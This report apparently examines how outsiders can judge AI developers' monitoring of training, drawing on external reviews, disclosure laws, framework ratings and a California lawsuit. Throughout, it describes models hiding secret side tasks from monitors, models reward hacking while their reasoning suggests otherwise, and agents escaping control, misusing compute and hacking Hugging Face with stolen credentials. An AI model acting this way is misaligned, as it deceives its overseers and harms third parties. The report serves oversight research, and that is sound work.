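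OpenAI did not release some of the information needed to settle these questions. It did not publish the scale of its RL, which is commercially sensitive, so Redwood could not calculate how strong the pressure had been. It was also unclear how much of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training the 1.5% referred to. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought the power-seeking example was unlikely but could not share their reasons. They might have known, for instance, that monitors had covered enough transcripts to detect such statements. The post also did not report how much of the variation in reward the CoT explained, a direct measure that Redwood wanted.

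How convincing the investigation is therefore depends on how much a reader trusts OpenAI. Redwood found it very reasonable if the missing information favoured the company, and somewhat weaker on the published evidence alone. Redwood considered it "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who suspected OpenAI of selecting evidence to reassure the public. The review is a useful outside check on the argument, but Redwood relied on OpenAI's account and discussions with its staff, so it could not confirm the result independently.

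### Signs of damage in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's findings were less reassuring. In April, the company did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it plausible that the error had made the model better at keeping secrets or at reasoning without writing down the important parts.

One test from that time was only partly reassuring. Researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematical problems with a paraphrase, and its performance did not suffer. If the model had been hiding information in its exact choice of words, the paraphrase should have destroyed that information. But accidental grading is more likely to teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning, and paraphrasing does not reveal omissions.

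According to thezvi, Anthropic believed by August that the exposure had substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview. Its evidence came from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model does an ordinary task while trying to complete a secret side task without alerting a monitor. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* says that Mythos Preview was noticeably better at concealment when the monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic did not find that the model's reasoning had become more unfaithful (misrepresenting how the model reached its answers), and the model may simply have been disclosing less.

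Mythos Preview had the highest share of exposed attempts and a clear sign of damage, as one would expect if the exposure caused the damage. However, it was also far more capable than Opus 4.6, and a more capable model might conceal a side task better however it was trained. Retraining Mythos Preview without the error, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4 Instant, would help separate these explanations. The test may also understate how well the model could hide an aim of its own. Anthropic notes that SHADE-Arena puts the secret task in the prompt, which may make the model more likely to reveal it by accident.

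A Redwood Research researcher guessed in April that Anthropic's models in general wrote down much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's did, and that accidental grading of the reasoning was not the main cause. Redwood suggests instead that Claude models do not separate their thinking sharply from their answers and sometimes think in the answer itself, so training that rewards a polished answer may also polish the thinking, even when no grader sees the CoT.

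### When grading makes reasoning less reliable

OpenAI's models appeared to withstand the pressure of having their reasoning graded, but Anthropic's apparently did not. In earlier experiments, models that OpenAI penalised in 2025 for revealing their cheating learned to conceal it, while in other studies the reasoning stayed readable under pressure.

Researchers have since proposed an explanation based on whether the rewards conflict. They divide the total reward into one part that depends on the output and another that depends on the text of the CoT. The output reward shapes the thinking a model has to do, and the CoT reward shapes the words it writes while doing it. Three relationships are possible:

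| Relationship | Example | Predicted effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| In conflict | The output reward favours cheating on a test, but the CoT reward penalises any mention of cheating | The reasoning becomes misleading |
| Independent | The CoT reward asks only for capital letters, so the model can still write out its plan to cheat | Little or no effect |
| Aligned | The CoT reward favours sound steps, which also lead to better answers | The reasoning becomes more useful |

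The researchers tested these predictions by having models insert a backdoor into code or keep track of a series of coin flips. They gave the models different pairs of rewards and measured whether a monitor could still find the relevant reasoning. Monitorability fell sharply when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they were independent or aligned. In the coin task, a length penalty caused a conflict because it pushed the model towards abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with confidence. Conflicting rewards were also much harder for models to satisfy, which may explain why some earlier experiments produced no concealment.

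These are small tasks with rewards designed for the purpose, and the explanation assumes that a model's reasoning starts out transparent. Even so, it suggests that the share of exposed attempts is a poor measure of the damage. Exposing the reasoning may do nothing on a mathematics problem if honest working earns full marks. It is much more dangerous on a coding task with a loophole, because the model gains from cheating and the grader may penalise it for admitting this. Exposure of 1% concentrated in tasks with loopholes could therefore do more damage than 8% spread over tasks without them. Neither company's percentages separate the two kinds of task.

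Keeping the CoT away from graders may not be enough either. AISI researchers Golechha, Black and Bloom told models about loopholes in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit these. During RL, the models learned to exploit the loopholes anyway. In one run with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its starting version, the model cheated while its reasoning suggested otherwise. In a run without the penalty, the model's reasoning was consistent with its cheating.

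Conflicting rewards could explain this result. The starting model had been asked not to cheat, so it would seldom write out a plan to cheat. The penalty would discourage the trained model from writing one too, even though the tests still rewarded cheating. With only two runs, the difference could also be chance. If it holds up, a developer could correctly report that no grader had ever seen the CoT and still have a model whose reasoning misleads its monitors.

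Redwood Research suspects these indirect effects could matter more than the accident at OpenAI. Rewards for outputs can influence the reasoning, and developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones, which can pass on misleading habits. Anthropic also used the CoT to filter some of the earlier models' transcripts included in Mythos Preview's training data. Redwood therefore warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on preventing direct grading.

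### Developers that have reported no such error

Outsiders know of these errors only because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed them. OpenAI published a detailed investigation in one post and asked Redwood for criticism beforehand. Anthropic spread its disclosures over four documents. Its most complete figures take up a short part of a 186-page report, but that part covers more models and includes evidence of harm. Outsiders can't tell from these disclosures which company made more mistakes, because each published what its own searches had found, and Anthropic's later searches kept finding more.

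Redwood Research's experience shows that outsiders can infer little from a developer's silence about such errors. In its April criticism of Anthropic, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently having kept the CoT out of its training signal. Redwood had good reasons to think so, since OpenAI's models were quite willing to describe their intention to misbehave and Redwood had heard that staff were working hard to protect the CoT. Within weeks, OpenAI disclosed that its graders had been reading some of the CoT.

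The same caution applies to Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, none of which is known to have reported an accident of this kind. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer has made the error, and a 30% chance that a developer that had made it would both discover and publish it. Hearing nothing should then lower the outsider's estimate that the developer made the error only to about 41%. Silence would be stronger evidence against an error if the developer were known to search for such errors and publish the results.

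Two admissions also don't establish that every developer has made the error, since a company that searched and found nothing would have had less reason to publish a post about it. Still, the error is easy to make when many teams build RL environments separately. Redwood speculates that this is how it happened at Anthropic, and other large developers may well work in a similar way.

Some developers may have no accidental grading to report because they let graders read the reasoning on purpose, as DeepSeek did. To compare companies, an outsider would first have to ask whether each one prohibits grading the reasoning, then whether it has searched its past runs for violations, how much of the training that search covered, and what it found.

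## Outside reviewers admitted by the developers

An outsider can answer those questions only with the developer's help, because the company holds the transcripts, the graders' inputs and the monitors' records. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside reviewers see some of this material, and Google and Meta have contributed to one joint study. Some reviewers only read a report that the company had already written, while others worked on its premises. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the access of an employee. The two companies have usually kept the right to redact material from a reviewer's report before publication.

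### Reviews of Anthropic's written case

The lightest kind of review tests whether a developer's argument is coherent. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material. A reviewer who has both versions can judge whether the redactions keep anything from the public that would change the conclusion.

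In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR published a review of each version and explained how the two reviews differed. In May, METR (2026) also published two versions of its review of the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research and development (R&D). Paired reviews help readers see which objections a company answered by changing its text.

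Anthropic had argued that catastrophic risk from automated R&D was very low for models no more capable than Opus 4.6. METR's updated May review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. METR was not claiming that the risk was high. METR has access only with Anthropic's permission, so its willingness to publish the criticism is some evidence of independence.

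METR's October review of the misalignment argument matters more for monitoring. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after feedback from the company. The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this more to the models' limited capabilities than to Anthropic's safeguards. They criticised the coverage of the monitoring and the slowness of human review.

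The "low risk" verdict is a much weaker endorsement of Anthropic's monitoring than it sounds, because a model that cannot carry out a damaging plan poses little risk even if nobody reads its transcripts. That reason for low risk weakens as models improve, but flaws in the monitoring remain until someone fixes them. The reviewers' criticisms are therefore better evidence of how well Anthropic's monitors work than the overall verdict is.

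Faster human review also helps only if the monitor flags the right cases. In one incident, a monitor flagged about 1% of a model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. For 100 actions, that would mean about one flag with the reasoning and 50 without it. One flag can be enough to start an investigation, but staff would have no reason to treat it as special if the monitor also flagged 1% of harmless actions, as the one in the worked example does.

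Reading a model's reasoning usually helps a monitor but can also mislead it, as Anthropic's tests on the Mythos 5 transcripts showed. An outside reviewer would therefore want to run a monitor on the same transcripts with and without the reasoning, which requires access to the monitor.

### What four companies supplied to METR

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR models and non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. The report covered the AI agents that the companies were using internally in February and March, so even a good result would not have shown that a company monitored its training runs.

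METR's June progress report (METR, 2026) says that one of its researchers spent weeks working inside Anthropic. The researcher had access to internal systems and tested the software that monitors Anthropic's agents for severe misbehaviour. METR's description implies that it did nothing equivalent for this study at Google, Meta or OpenAI, the other three companies it examined.

Ranking the companies by the problems METR found is risky. Suppose two developers have equally good monitors, but METR spends weeks attacking one and only reads documents about the other. METR will probably find more faults in the first, and that company may look worse because it allowed the more demanding test. A fair ranking would need the same test at each company, with similar access and time.

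In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on much wider access to Anthropic. Anthropic supplied a private version of its August report and extensive other non-public data. The review covered automated R&D, not monitoring, but it shows what a reviewer can do with a developer's private data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

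*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the blog rud.is, observed that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated R&D as low but had become noticeably less confident in that rating, because models were scoring close to the maximum on its best task-based tests. Such tests can no longer show how much better the next model is, so reviewers need other evidence, such as records of how staff use the models, and most of that evidence is private.

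### Six days and three weeks at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating what the agents had done. OpenAI had planned for two days, but it invited the investigators back twice to review more data and run more experiments because the data it first supplied had limitations.

The terms limited the investigators to examining activity from July 7 to July 13 and answering seven agreed questions, which did not include how the behaviour had arisen or whether it was part of a wider pattern. They could read what the agents had written, but they could not ask new questions of the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the model either. Without it, the investigators could not run the kind of experiments that Anthropic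 later ran on Claude's intrusions.

People could not read all the transcripts in six days, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although the model had played a minor part in the attack. Its assessments of the agents were sometimes lenient. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent-looking description, and the model's analysis did not clearly describe this as malicious or deceptive. METR saw no evidence that the model had understated the deception on purpose. Even so, an investigator who depends on the developer's own models may miss what those models miss. Having a different company's model read the same transcripts would be a useful check.

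OpenAI also covered the cost of computing, which METR estimated at about $400,000 at customer prices, and could redact the published report. Critics argued that the inquiry was not independent because OpenAI controlled its scope, the text of the report and whether the investigators would be invited back. This is a fair reason not to treat the report as a full audit. But outsiders learned details of the agents' behaviour that they would otherwise have had only from OpenAI, and the investigators clearly stated the limits of their access.

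METR and Redwood carried out a separate pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system from July 21 to August 11. Each organisation sent one researcher, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two could consult internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They were accompanied on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but only a broad summary was made public, in October.

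Outside tests found gaps in what the monitors covered at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies have since repaired many of these gaps, although METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's repairs when they published. METR thought current models would have found it very hard to exploit the gaps at Anthropic.

Two people working for three weeks found problems that were new to OpenAI. This suggests that outside testing is worthwhile and that a longer review would probably have found more.

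Preparing material for outside reviewers can itself uncover misbehaviour. Work on transcripts for METR led Anthropic to discover the January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

A short visit is enough to review a single incident or a fixed version of a monitoring system. To follow a training run, an assessor needs to stay with the developer, because the run can last much longer and the monitors may change along the way. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Both companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement whose signatories promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

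Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic said it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. Evaluators would see the withheld information and publish evidence and conclusions about the risks.

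CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Without customer data, METR cannot directly check how well Anthropic monitors its customers' conversations. The three exclusions do not obviously prevent METR from reading transcripts of RL training, but its access to them depends on what Anthropic's risk teams can open.

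Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Third-tier evaluators also get access like an employee's, with publication rights similar to those in the second tier. METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is in the first and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of the August risk report.

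Arrangements with outside evaluators can differ greatly, even at the same company. Accenture, a large consulting firm, was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. Its AI business, Faculty, is to evaluate models, attack them to find weaknesses and assess whether they behave as intended. But CNA reported in October that every arrangement except METR's was at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights than METR's.

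### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the work, the assessors can use model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and documentation, and can speak to the staff responsible. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes how the four divide the work.

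METR's part is the most relevant to OpenAI's claim that it reviews every frontier training run. METR will carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest RL run. METR could use them to measure the monitor's coverage, detection rate and response times independently of OpenAI. It is not yet known whether it will measure all three and publish the numbers.

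Apollo will test four claims that together make up a case that OpenAI's models are not secretly working against their developers:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong evaluations and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

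The claims depend on each other. Finding no subversion attempts during internal use would be much less reassuring if monitors could not detect the reasoning behind subversion. Accidental grading of the chain of thought would matter for the first claim, and Apollo's access includes training data and records of when staff intervened in training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, or about 100 person-weeks, compared with six person-weeks in the summer pilot. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims.

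Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces its output. Its researchers will analyse models during training runs, mainly to monitor and debug them. This could help with a model whose written reasoning reveals too little. Goodfire will publish its findings, but the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a specialist supplier's than an auditor's. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment evaluations that OpenAI runs after RL and other post-training.

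Thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge because they do not give employee-level access. He reported that former OpenAI safety researchers considered the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and says longer embedded engagements will follow. It presented them as support for its commitments under the White House accord, which are looser than Altman's pledge. On the published terms, thezvi is right that access "based on what each evaluation needs" is narrower than an employee's, since somebody has to decide what an evaluation needs. The difference may not matter much for a study of a single training run, but it would matter a great deal to an assessor who came across something unexpected in another part of the company.

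### Who decides what the public reads

Before these agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, Reuters reported in October. The companies feared leaks of trade secrets, but the information they want to protect can also be evidence of risk. For example, Redwood did not know the scale of OpenAI's RL when it reviewed the accidental grading.

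| Review | What the developer could remove | What the reviewers could say about removals |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's misalignment argument, October 2026 | Any part, or the whole review | METR stated that Anthropic had removed nothing |
| METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Sensitive information | They could not independently disclose redactions |
| METR on Anthropic's automated R&D, November 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had used the right, and whether findings depended significantly on the missing text |
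| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Narrowly defined information, with no veto over findings | METR can question redactions publicly without revealing the content |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

The right to disclose a redaction is weaker than the right to refuse one, but it helps readers interpret the report. If reviewers can't mention redactions, readers can't tell whether a clean summary means that the reviewers found little or that the developer removed a good deal. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations, and the later agreements provide it.

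The November work on R&D still shows how much a redaction can limit what readers can verify. In its fuller report, METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI systems doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic had redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, which thezvi complained about in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR acknowledged that the public version left out some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Readers know that the evidence exists and what METR thinks it supports, but they have to take METR's interpretation on trust.

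At OpenAI, Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was switched off for a week during a run. Apollo can report this if the logs confirm it. If nobody kept the logs, Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can say only that it declined and how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken recollections and gossip, but it also gives the company the most control over unrecorded events, which are the ones an assessor most needs to ask staff about.

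The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and the limits of access. Private interviews would make it easier for employees to be frank, but an assessor under a restriction like the one on Apollo might still be unable to publish what they said.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks the discussion of auditing starts in the wrong place. Companies rarely make structured, standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. An accountant can check a company's books against shared rules, but an evaluator asked whether a training run is "adequately monitored" has no such rules,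 so two competent evaluators could see the same evidence and disagree. If they keep the evidence private, other researchers cannot tell which of them is right, and the field does not develop better standards.

Anthropic in effect replies that some evidence is too dangerous or too valuable to publish. This justifies only limited secrecy. Publishing a detection rate or a typical response time would probably help an attacker much less than publishing a list of the monitor's weaknesses, and readers would learn far more from it than from an evaluator's assurance that the monitoring is good.

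### Funding, business ties and six people

Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer it assesses, a condition Accenture does not meet. A critical finding could harm a profitable relationship, and that risk could influence Accenture's work even if nobody at Anthropic asks for a change.

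Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for access, reporting and funding are not yet settled, and it has discussed pilots with non-profits that would cover their own costs. It has also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might meet this standard because it is large and has many other clients, but it would still have the conflict of interest that the open letter describes. Giving Accenture's team the same publication rights as METR would be a clearer safeguard, because readers could then see the team's criticisms and any dispute over redactions.

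METR is in a better position, though still not fully independent. It assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, which removes the most obvious financial pressure, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary of that assessment, with METR approving the final text. METR also relies on developers for access and, at least in the Hugging Face inquiry, for expensive computing. A developer that disliked its findings could stop inviting it. Developers choose their evaluators, and as long as outside review is voluntary, a company with poor monitoring can refuse it altogether.

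In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that a team of six is too small to audit a frontier developer. Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell replied that large banks get teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. He said six researchers would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and still not read everything. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement and hoped it would become standard. Both men work for companies that sell security services, so they have some commercial interest in more outside testing.

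Krell is right that six people cannot read everything. If each of them read 200 transcripts a day, they would need about 1,100 years to read the 481 million that Anthropic searched in the summer. But evaluators could test a monitor without reading every transcript, by planting 300 examples of misbehaviour among ordinary transcripts and counting how many of them the monitor flagged. If it caught 240, its detection rate on examples of that kind would be about 80%, give or take roughly five percentage points. A small team could do this in weeks, provided the developer let it choose the examples and publish the result.

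## What laws, court cases, ratings and staff reveal

People without access to a developer rely on the documents it must publish by law, researchers' ratings of those documents, court filings and employees' statements. Most of this evidence concerns general safety promises. The parts about monitoring usually concern evaluations or internal use, and very little of the evidence describes training runs.

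### What the disclosure laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which is a document explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, as Zhu explains in *Silent Revision* (2026). SB 53 also covers internal use. Developers must assess the catastrophic risks it creates and send the state quarterly summaries, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

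In the European Union, developers can show they comply with the AI Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025. Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months and send the EU's AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. They must also write model reports that describe how they use each model, including any use to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

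New York's RAISE Act will be a third source of private reports to regulators about internal use. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

A regulator may therefore learn much that the public does not. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what information about internal use developers must disclose. The duties described here are even vaguer about training. None of them requires developers to report the share of training transcripts they review or the share of misbehaviour their monitors catch.

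SB 53 also gives developers a reason to avoid precise promises. A developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) says it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to monitor every RL run clearly breaks its promise if it misses one, while a company that promises to monitor runs "where appropriate" could miss half and still argue that it kept its promise.

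### How OpenAI turned these duties into a public text

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of a separate framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU code. European officials may therefore have a fuller text than the public does.

The document covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models in internal use that might get around oversight. OpenAI says it may assess risks at any stage of a model's life, including development, but it does not specifically commit to reviewing training runs. It lists automated monitoring among the ways it might discover an incident, along with reports from employees, users, regulators and the press.

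OpenAI's procedure starts once somebody has found a possible incident, including what SB 53 calls a critical safety incident. Staff then judge its severity, alert the right teams, investigate the cause and decide whether the law requires a report to the authorities. The document sets no minimum share of training transcripts that must be read, so OpenAI could follow the procedure perfectly while reading only 5% of them.

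The document comes closest to addressing training monitoring in its three-tier scale for loss of control. A model reaches the second tier if, among other things, it can reliably evade several methods of detection, including chain-of-thought monitoring. At the third tier, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out an attempt to escape human control. OpenAI calls most of this scale exploratory. It says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds enough safeguards, and that it may approve continued development when the risk is acceptable. It does not say what would happen to a training run that produced a second-tier model.

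OpenAI's much stronger claim, that it monitors every RL run at Astra's level or above, comes from its own October account of the monitoring system. If OpenAI stopped monitoring all of these runs, it would not break any specific promise in the framework. It also would not have to report the change in the framework's changelog, which it promises to publish within 30 days of a material update.

### Proposed disclosures about internal use

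Charnock and colleagues suggest what developers could add. Their proposals concern models that do privileged work inside a company, such as AI research, creating training data or maintaining infrastructure. They would have developers disclose:

- which monitoring methods they use, such as probes or classifiers
- whether they have tried to make a model fool its monitors consistently
- how their models score on tests of misalignment and monitorability
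- which kinds of behaviour they look for, and how they plan to respond
- what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews

The last item does concern training, but readers would learn from it only whether people check the changes that AI agents and staff make to the training system. A developer could have an expert approve every change and still never look at what the model does during the run.

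Charnock and colleagues propose limiting public disclosures to summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. The same arrangement would suit training runs. But their list of examples omits coverage and detection rate, so a developer could answer every question about monitoring without giving the two numbers readers most need.

### What the ratings measure

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

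| Area | Median company | Best score on each criterion, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risks | 20% | 75% |

Monitoring falls mainly under risk treatment, which includes a part on continuous monitoring. In that part, the researchers check whether companies compare measurements with thresholds set in advance. A developer could apply this to training by promising, for example, that once a model reaches a certain level of hacking ability, the developer's monitors must catch at least 90% of planted test cases. If they caught fewer, training would stop until the developer had fixed the monitors.

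The frameworks fell well short of such promises. Stelling and colleagues found safeguards against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", and companies mostly described open research directions. Seven of the 12 also scored zero for involving internal auditors, who could at least check whether a promised monitor was running.

Even a high score would be weak evidence of what a company does, because the researchers scored only the text of its framework. They acknowledge that companies may not do what they document, and that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A developer that promises to monitor its training and never does would score better on that point than one that monitors everything without promising to. Similarly, Anthropic would have received no credit for the training reviews it carried out before it announced them.

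Stelling and colleagues describe an edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index that covers companies' safety practices more broadly than the frameworks alone, with 33 indicators in six areas. A company could earn a good overall grade from areas unrelated to monitoring, so a reader would need its score on the relevant indicator and the evidence behind that score.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose about their models. According to Zhu, it found that transparency had declined after an initial improvement. A company that reported reading 20% of its training transcripts could earn the same credit on such an index as one that reported reading 99%. Scoring this way is sensible for measuring openness, but it does not show which company monitors more.

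### Changes that developers did not announce

A rating also goes out of date when a developer revises its framework. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, studied how easily readers could find out what had changed. He collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and the developers' explanations of each revision. Seven developers had published at least two labelled versions. For these seven, Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments.

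Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the developer would disclose or what would follow from a result. Changing "will" to "may" counted as material, but rewording a sentence without weakening or strengthening it did not. He then asked whether someone who read only the developer's explanation would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

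Developers had published explanations for eight of the 12 pairs, which contained 392 material changes. Zhu classed 140 as announced, 134 as partly announced and 118 as silent. A partly announced change is one where the developer mentioned the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without giving the direction or substance of the change. This produces two versions of what he calls the silent revision rate:

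strict rate = (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

lenient rate = 118 / 392 = 30%

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments across all 12 pairs, 75% loosened a commitment by weakening it, removing it or moving it to another document. On the strict measure, 70% of the loosening changes were silent, compared with 52% of those that strengthened a commitment.

The latest revision that Zhu traced in this way at each of the five largest closed developers gives a similar picture:

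| Framework revision | Material changes | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta version to version 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 44 | No explanation published | No explanation published |

These rates are a poor basis for ranking the companies. DeepMind's rate is based on 27 changes, and its margin of error on the strict measure runs from 31% to 66%. Anthropic is more open than its row suggests, because it published marked-up copies showing every edit for five other revisions, though not for the large one in the table. xAI's row is the clearest, since the company explained none of the four revisions Zhu examined.

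In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI committed to "continue to enable external research and government access". Version 2 kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the 12 items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned the change. OpenAI has since given outside reviewers access, so the weaker commitment did not lead to less access in practice.

The lenient rate of 30% is more reliable than the strict rate of 64%. Zhu was the only human who classified the changes, and he used Anthropic's Claude models for the first pass and for later checks. When two other Claude models classified a sample, they often disagreed with him about whether a change was announced or partly announced, which affects only the strict rate. They agreed with him in 94% of cases on the distinction behind the lenient rate. However, models from the same family may make the same mistakes,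 and Anthropic is one of the companies in the study. Zhu has published the data, so other researchers can repeat the classification by hand.

The rate also depends on how finely one divides a framework. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell to 49%. He draws no conclusion about motives, since changelog writers may describe the changes they worked on and overlook the rest.

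SB 53 has not obviously made revisions easier to follow. The strict rate was 60% for revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% for those completed afterwards, but the difference means little because the first group has only three pairs and the second only five. Zhu wants the law to require a list of every material change and its direction, because a developer can justify a revision at length without stating exactly what changed.

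Such a list would help readers follow general safety promises. It would help less with training monitors, because developers make most of their specific claims about those in blog posts, system cards and risk reports, which Zhu's study does not treat as frameworks. It is worth saving a copy of any written promise one relies on, because Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without a new version label, two of them with material changes.

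### California's case against OpenAI

A court can demand evidence that a developer would not choose to publish. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about this.

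California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The state says that in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computing resources. It also says that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and that, by the company's own account, OpenAI learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

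The state claims that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

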